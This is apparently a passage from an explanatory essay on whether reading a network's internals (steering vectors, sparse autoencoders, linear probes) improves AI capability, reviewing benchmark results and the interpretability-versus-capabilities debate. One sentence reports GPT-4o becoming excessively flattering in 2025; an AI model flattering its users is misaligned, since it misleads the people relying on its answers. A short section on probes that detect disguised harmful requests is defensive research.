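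This requires full access to the network but very little understanding of it. The vector is a difference that tends to accompany the behaviour, and nobody has to know what each number in it means. The memory device that stimulated epilepsy patients when they were unlikely to learn well similarly relied on correlations.

Adding a × v to the model's activity h has little effect when a is small and does damage when a is large. This is partly because later layers rescale the activity to a standard size before using it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. Suppose h has length 10, and v has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. After rescaling, the original information keeps 10 ÷ √(100 + a²) of its strength. That is 98% when a is 2, 71% when a is 10 and 32% when a is 30, by which point too little information about the question may remain for the model to answer it. Training also adjusted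 the later layers only for the kinds of activity that normally reach them, so their response to anything far outside that range is unpredictable.

### Splitting activity into features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents many more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to untangle them. It turns the activity x into a much longer list of features, z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

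z = σ(xW + b)

x̂ = zD + c

Here W, D, b and c are weights, σ sets weak features to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used SAEs with about 131,000 features on Google's model Gemma-2-9B, of which only about ten were active at a time.

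Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers guess what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it, and can check the guess by forcing the feature to a high value. In 2024 Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. The model's answers to unrelated questions began to mention the bridge, and in some answers it described itself as the bridge. The researchers had found the right feature and could control it precisely, but this didn't make the model more capable.

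Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with an SAE's. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two large SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Some features may therefore reflect the method more than the model.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can already change a model's behaviour without looking inside it, either by giving it instructions in the prompt or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. Knowledge of internals is useful in practice only if it adds to what these methods achieve.

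Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the options on two sizes of Gemma-2. They tried to make the models work particular concepts, 500 for each layer they tested, into answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, on whether it followed the instruction and on its fluency. The overall score was

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

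Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, but any zero makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't do well by filling the answer with nonsense about the concept.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | Trains a small addition to the model on examples | 0.741 |
| LoRA, another fine-tuning method | Trains a small change to the weights on examples | 0.615 |
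| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | Steers with a vector trained on examples | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | Steers with the simple v described above | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Steers with one feature | 0.165 |

Prompting and fine-tuning did best. The only steering method that came close was ReFT-r1, which had trained its vector on examples. But two other steering methods that also trained on examples scored below 0.1, worse than the SAE. With every steering method, increasing a made the models worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, increasing a made the models use the concept more at first and then less, much as performance rises and falls on the inverted-U curve for dopamine.

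Jørgensen and Hansen showed that the SAE scored low partly because its features were poorly labeled. Language models had written the labels by looking at texts that activated each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the best 50 matches for each site. For several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, though prompting was still better. This supports a mild version of the complexity view, in which partial knowledge helps if it is correct and concerns the right part. But keeping only the best matches also made the task easier, since many concepts may have no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

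In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a different problem, detecting harmful requests. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction in the model's activity from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of disguised request it hadn't trained on. No single SAE feature did well. A combination of about 20 worked on familiar requests but clearly less well on new ones. The team decided to put less effort into SAEs.

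This result counts against SAEs more than against internal knowledge in general, because the linear probe also reads the model's activity. The probe works when researchers already know what they are looking for and have examples of it. The SAEs had one success. The team used them to discover that harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then removed these false clues. Cleaner data can make a better model, so this is one practical use of internal knowledge. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with the DeepMind project, found that simpler methods were about as good at finding such clues.

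### Why complete access doesn't reveal what a part does

Interpretability researchers can run experiments that neuroscientists can't, but both can misread their results in the same ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two fields draw conclusions, and two of its distinctions matter here.

A system can contain information without using it. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will classify it. Language models also encode facts about grammar that their task doesn't require. Strengthening such a signal might therefore have no effect on performance.

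A part can also matter to a behaviour without doing what researchers think it does. When researchers suddenly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird can't sing properly, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden change seems to disrupt other circuits that can produce the song. Later parts of a language model can also partly compensate when researchers remove some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens. How much they compensate varies with the text.

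The microprocessor study had the same difficulty, even with perfect data on a much simpler device. Access to the internals at least makes such mistakes easier to correct. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a part is supposed to do and predicting what else should change if that is right, which is slow work even when every number is visible.

### Steering models towards better mathematics

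AxBench tests whether a method can put a topic into an answer, which has little to do with intelligence. Mathematics is a better test of ability. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.1's correct solutions to 160 problems with attempts by three smaller, much weaker models. They used the difference in internal activity to calculate vectors meant to push each smaller model towards better reasoning. They chose the layer and the strength using 60 other problems.

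They then tested the models on 280 new problems from the same collection, MATH500, and on problems from two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. On MATH500, the best vectors came from linear probes, which tied with one other method on Gemma. The table shows accuracy without steering and with these vectors:

| Model | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4% → 84.3% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 10.0% → 16.7% |
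| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% → 51.8% | 25.0% → 27.5% | 6.7% → 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% → 51.1% | 12.5% → 12.5% | 0% → 0% |

On MATH500, the three models solved eight, nine and two more problems out of 280. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, especially since they come from the best of several methods. The competition results are even noisier. The percentages imply 30 AIME problems, so Qwen solved two more and Llama one fewer. Another method raised Qwen's AIME score from three problems to eight, but that was the best result among 16 combinations of model and method. An instruction in the prompt raised it to six.

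Prompting wasn't reliably better at mathematics. It lowered the MATH500 scores of Qwen and Gemma by about two points each and raised Llama's by nearly four. Neither method seems to have done much for models that had already been trained extensively.

Steering could also sharply reduce accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used a linear probe's vector to make Llama write shorter solutions, the solutions became 23% shorter and accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. Asking Llama for shorter solutions made them 30% shorter, and accuracy fell only to 47%.

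An earlier experiment found larger gains from steering. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that steering raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to 58.7%. But the steering vector worked by making the model begin its answers with the word "First", and typing that word for the model gave a similar score. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt gave a much higher score than steering.

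### Drawing out an ability or creating one

Starting with "First" gets the model to solve the problem step by step, which it could already do but often didn't. It doesn't teach the model any mathematics. Giving a model an ability it lacked also raises the score, but that is a different kind of improvement.

One way to test whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable is to let the original model try many times. If it solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave base models, which have learned only to predict text, many attempts at each problem. The base models often solved as many problems as versions trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and sometimes they solved more. Much of that training seems to have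 made existing abilities more reliable. The test is imperfect because a wrong method can occasionally give the right answer.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) show in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that a small change can draw out an ability. They froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors. Training a vector at every layer can match full fine-tuning on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this adds about 100,000 parameters to a model with over seven billion.

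They then trained a vector for the last layer alone, which closed more than half the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. They found that the vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". When they started the base model's answers with "To", its average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by 10 or 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the favoured word was "Step".

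Reading the network's internals therefore led to an improvement that anyone can make by typing two letters. But trial and reward had produced the vector before anyone explained it, as happened with stimulants. Vectors at earlier layers worked in ways that no single word can reproduce, and Sinii and colleagues explained these vectors less completely.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the skill of a trained reasoning model inside its base model. They used it as a test of what training had added:

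1. They used a small SAE to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal.
2. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.
3. They let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it.
4. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, they looked up which type of step the reasoning model was taking and added the matching vector to the base model.

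They measured how much of the difference between the two models this recovered:

share recovered = (steered score − base score) ÷ (reasoning model's score − base score)

Some of the reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Others had learned by distillation, which means copying solutions written by a stronger model. These are four of the nine pairs, with their scores on MATH500:

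| Base model | How the reasoning model learned | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. In the reinforcement learning pairs, it changed only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the steering vectors with random ones of the same size in two of these pairs, the base models did worse than with no steering, so the gain depended on the vectors' directions and wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

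Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. They admit that their vectors may be bad at capturing what distillation adds. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives some independent support. In that study, adding a direction from a base model's activity to the corresponding reasoning model made the reasoning model backtrack, or return to an earlier step and try again, but adding the same direction to the base model didn't. The base model already contained something that the reasoning model used for backtracking, but hadn't learned to use it that way.

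These gains are far larger than the two or three points that Cai and colleagues found. One explanation, on the evolutionary view, is that the base models had been trained to predict text rather than solve problems, so they still had easy improvements left. The models in *RealControlBench* had already been trained further, which had probably used up many of the improvements that a single vector could make.

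However, Venhoff's method does not give developers a way to make AI smarter, because it uses a trained reasoning model to determine when to steer, so they must already have a better model. The steered model scored below the trained one in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The exception was the smallest pair of models, where the steered model scored less than one point higher.

### The dispute over interpretability and capabilities

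AI safety researchers have worried for years that successful interpretability research could also make AI more capable. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he supported the research, but that anyone who gained enough understanding to make AI much more capable should keep it private. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the same risk that year, noting that someone who knows how a network does a task might see how to design a better one or train one more cheaply. They thought researchers should usually publish, because the work also helps to make AI safe, but should consider the risk in each case. Both pieces were mainly about what might happen if interpretability research succeeded.

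In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that this research has already led to better models. Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, also worked on AxBench, in which most interpretability methods lost badly. One of his clearest examples, and the oldest, is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what each part of a leading image classifier responded to. They saw that the first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that it sampled the image too sparsely. They redesigned the layer with smaller filters placed closer together and trained the network again. The share of images for which the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from about 18% to 16.5%.

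This was a gain in ability on a task the original network had already trained for thoroughly, and it came from understanding only a small part of the network. That is evidence against the claim that partial knowledge is useless. Like doctors treating Parkinson's disease, Zeiler and Fergus had found a fault, so they knew what to change. They still needed training to find the new weights.

Two of Potts's other examples concern the design of newer networks. Researchers found that language models contain induction heads, which continue a pattern by finding where it occurred earlier, and this finding informed later designs such as H3. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that large image networks were storing information about the whole image in patches of plain background, which degraded the information about what those patches showed. They gave the networks a few blank tokens to use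 instead, and performance on some tasks improved.

Potts says he could make a very long list, but some of his examples depend on a broad definition of interpretability. He includes better ways of representing word order, which allowed models to handle much longer texts, and says that "interpretability in a broad sense" guided this work. If every careful look at how a network behaves counts as interpretability, almost any progress in AI supports his case. He concedes that researchers need more concrete successes. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its answers, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to a particular circuit.

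Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided, because a succinct explanation of a large network may not exist. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so an explanation the length of a 300-page book, or about 600 kilobytes, would have to be more than three million times smaller than the model. If people could write a few pages of rules for recognising a cat or holding a conversation, they wouldn't have needed to train networks to do it. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study broad patterns in a network's activity, which is the approach behind many steering vectors.

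Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against the possibility of a complete explanation that a person could read, but weaker against useful partial explanations, because Zeiler and Fergus needed to understand only one bad layer. Potts answers that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists haven't given up on living things. But people designed only the training process, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is about the networks it produces.

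Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They write that the main obstacle to a theory of neural networks is complexity rather than lack of access, since researchers can already measure everything in a network. They add that developers found most of today's training methods by trial and error, and that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. But they expect simple laws to describe overall quantities, such as how errors fall as networks grow, just as engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe without following each molecule.

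Some of the theory of neural networks already saves money. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how the best training settings change with size. They tuned the settings on a network with 40 million weights, then used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger network beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning cost only 7% as much as one full training run. Partial theory improved a network here, but it was a theory of how networks learn, and using it did not require reading the weights of a trained model.

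### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors. In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, the company said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

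Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. If writing code used to take 40% of a research project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would still take 60% as long as before, so it would go only 1.7 times as fast. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. This is consistent with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safety report on a model it released in September, which found no sustained twofold acceleration. The calculation is rough, because AI can also do useful work that nobody would have had time for, while experiments may have to wait for computers however quickly someone writes the code.

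All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model and used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads. A share of code can also mislead, because a thousand routine lines count for more than one line that fixes a serious error. The rise from below 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be entirely an artefact of the ratings, but outsiders can't check how much of it is real.

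The figures also don't separate reading a network's weights from other research. Claude presumably writes some code for interpretability experiments, since Anthropic has a team that runs them. But building a model mostly takes software for preparing data, training networks and testing the results. The research agents in *Rehearse* and *Auto Research with Specialist Agents*, whose methods are public, improved networks without working out what the weights had learned. The share of AI-led research that depends on reading weights is unknown, but probably small.

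That could change, because AI systems can do interpretability research too. Language models already label hundreds of thousands of SAE features, a job that would take people years. Their labels were too poor for good steering in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen got better results from human-written tags. A more capable model might write better labels, and it could test each one by changing the feature and checking whether the network's behavior changes as expected from the label.
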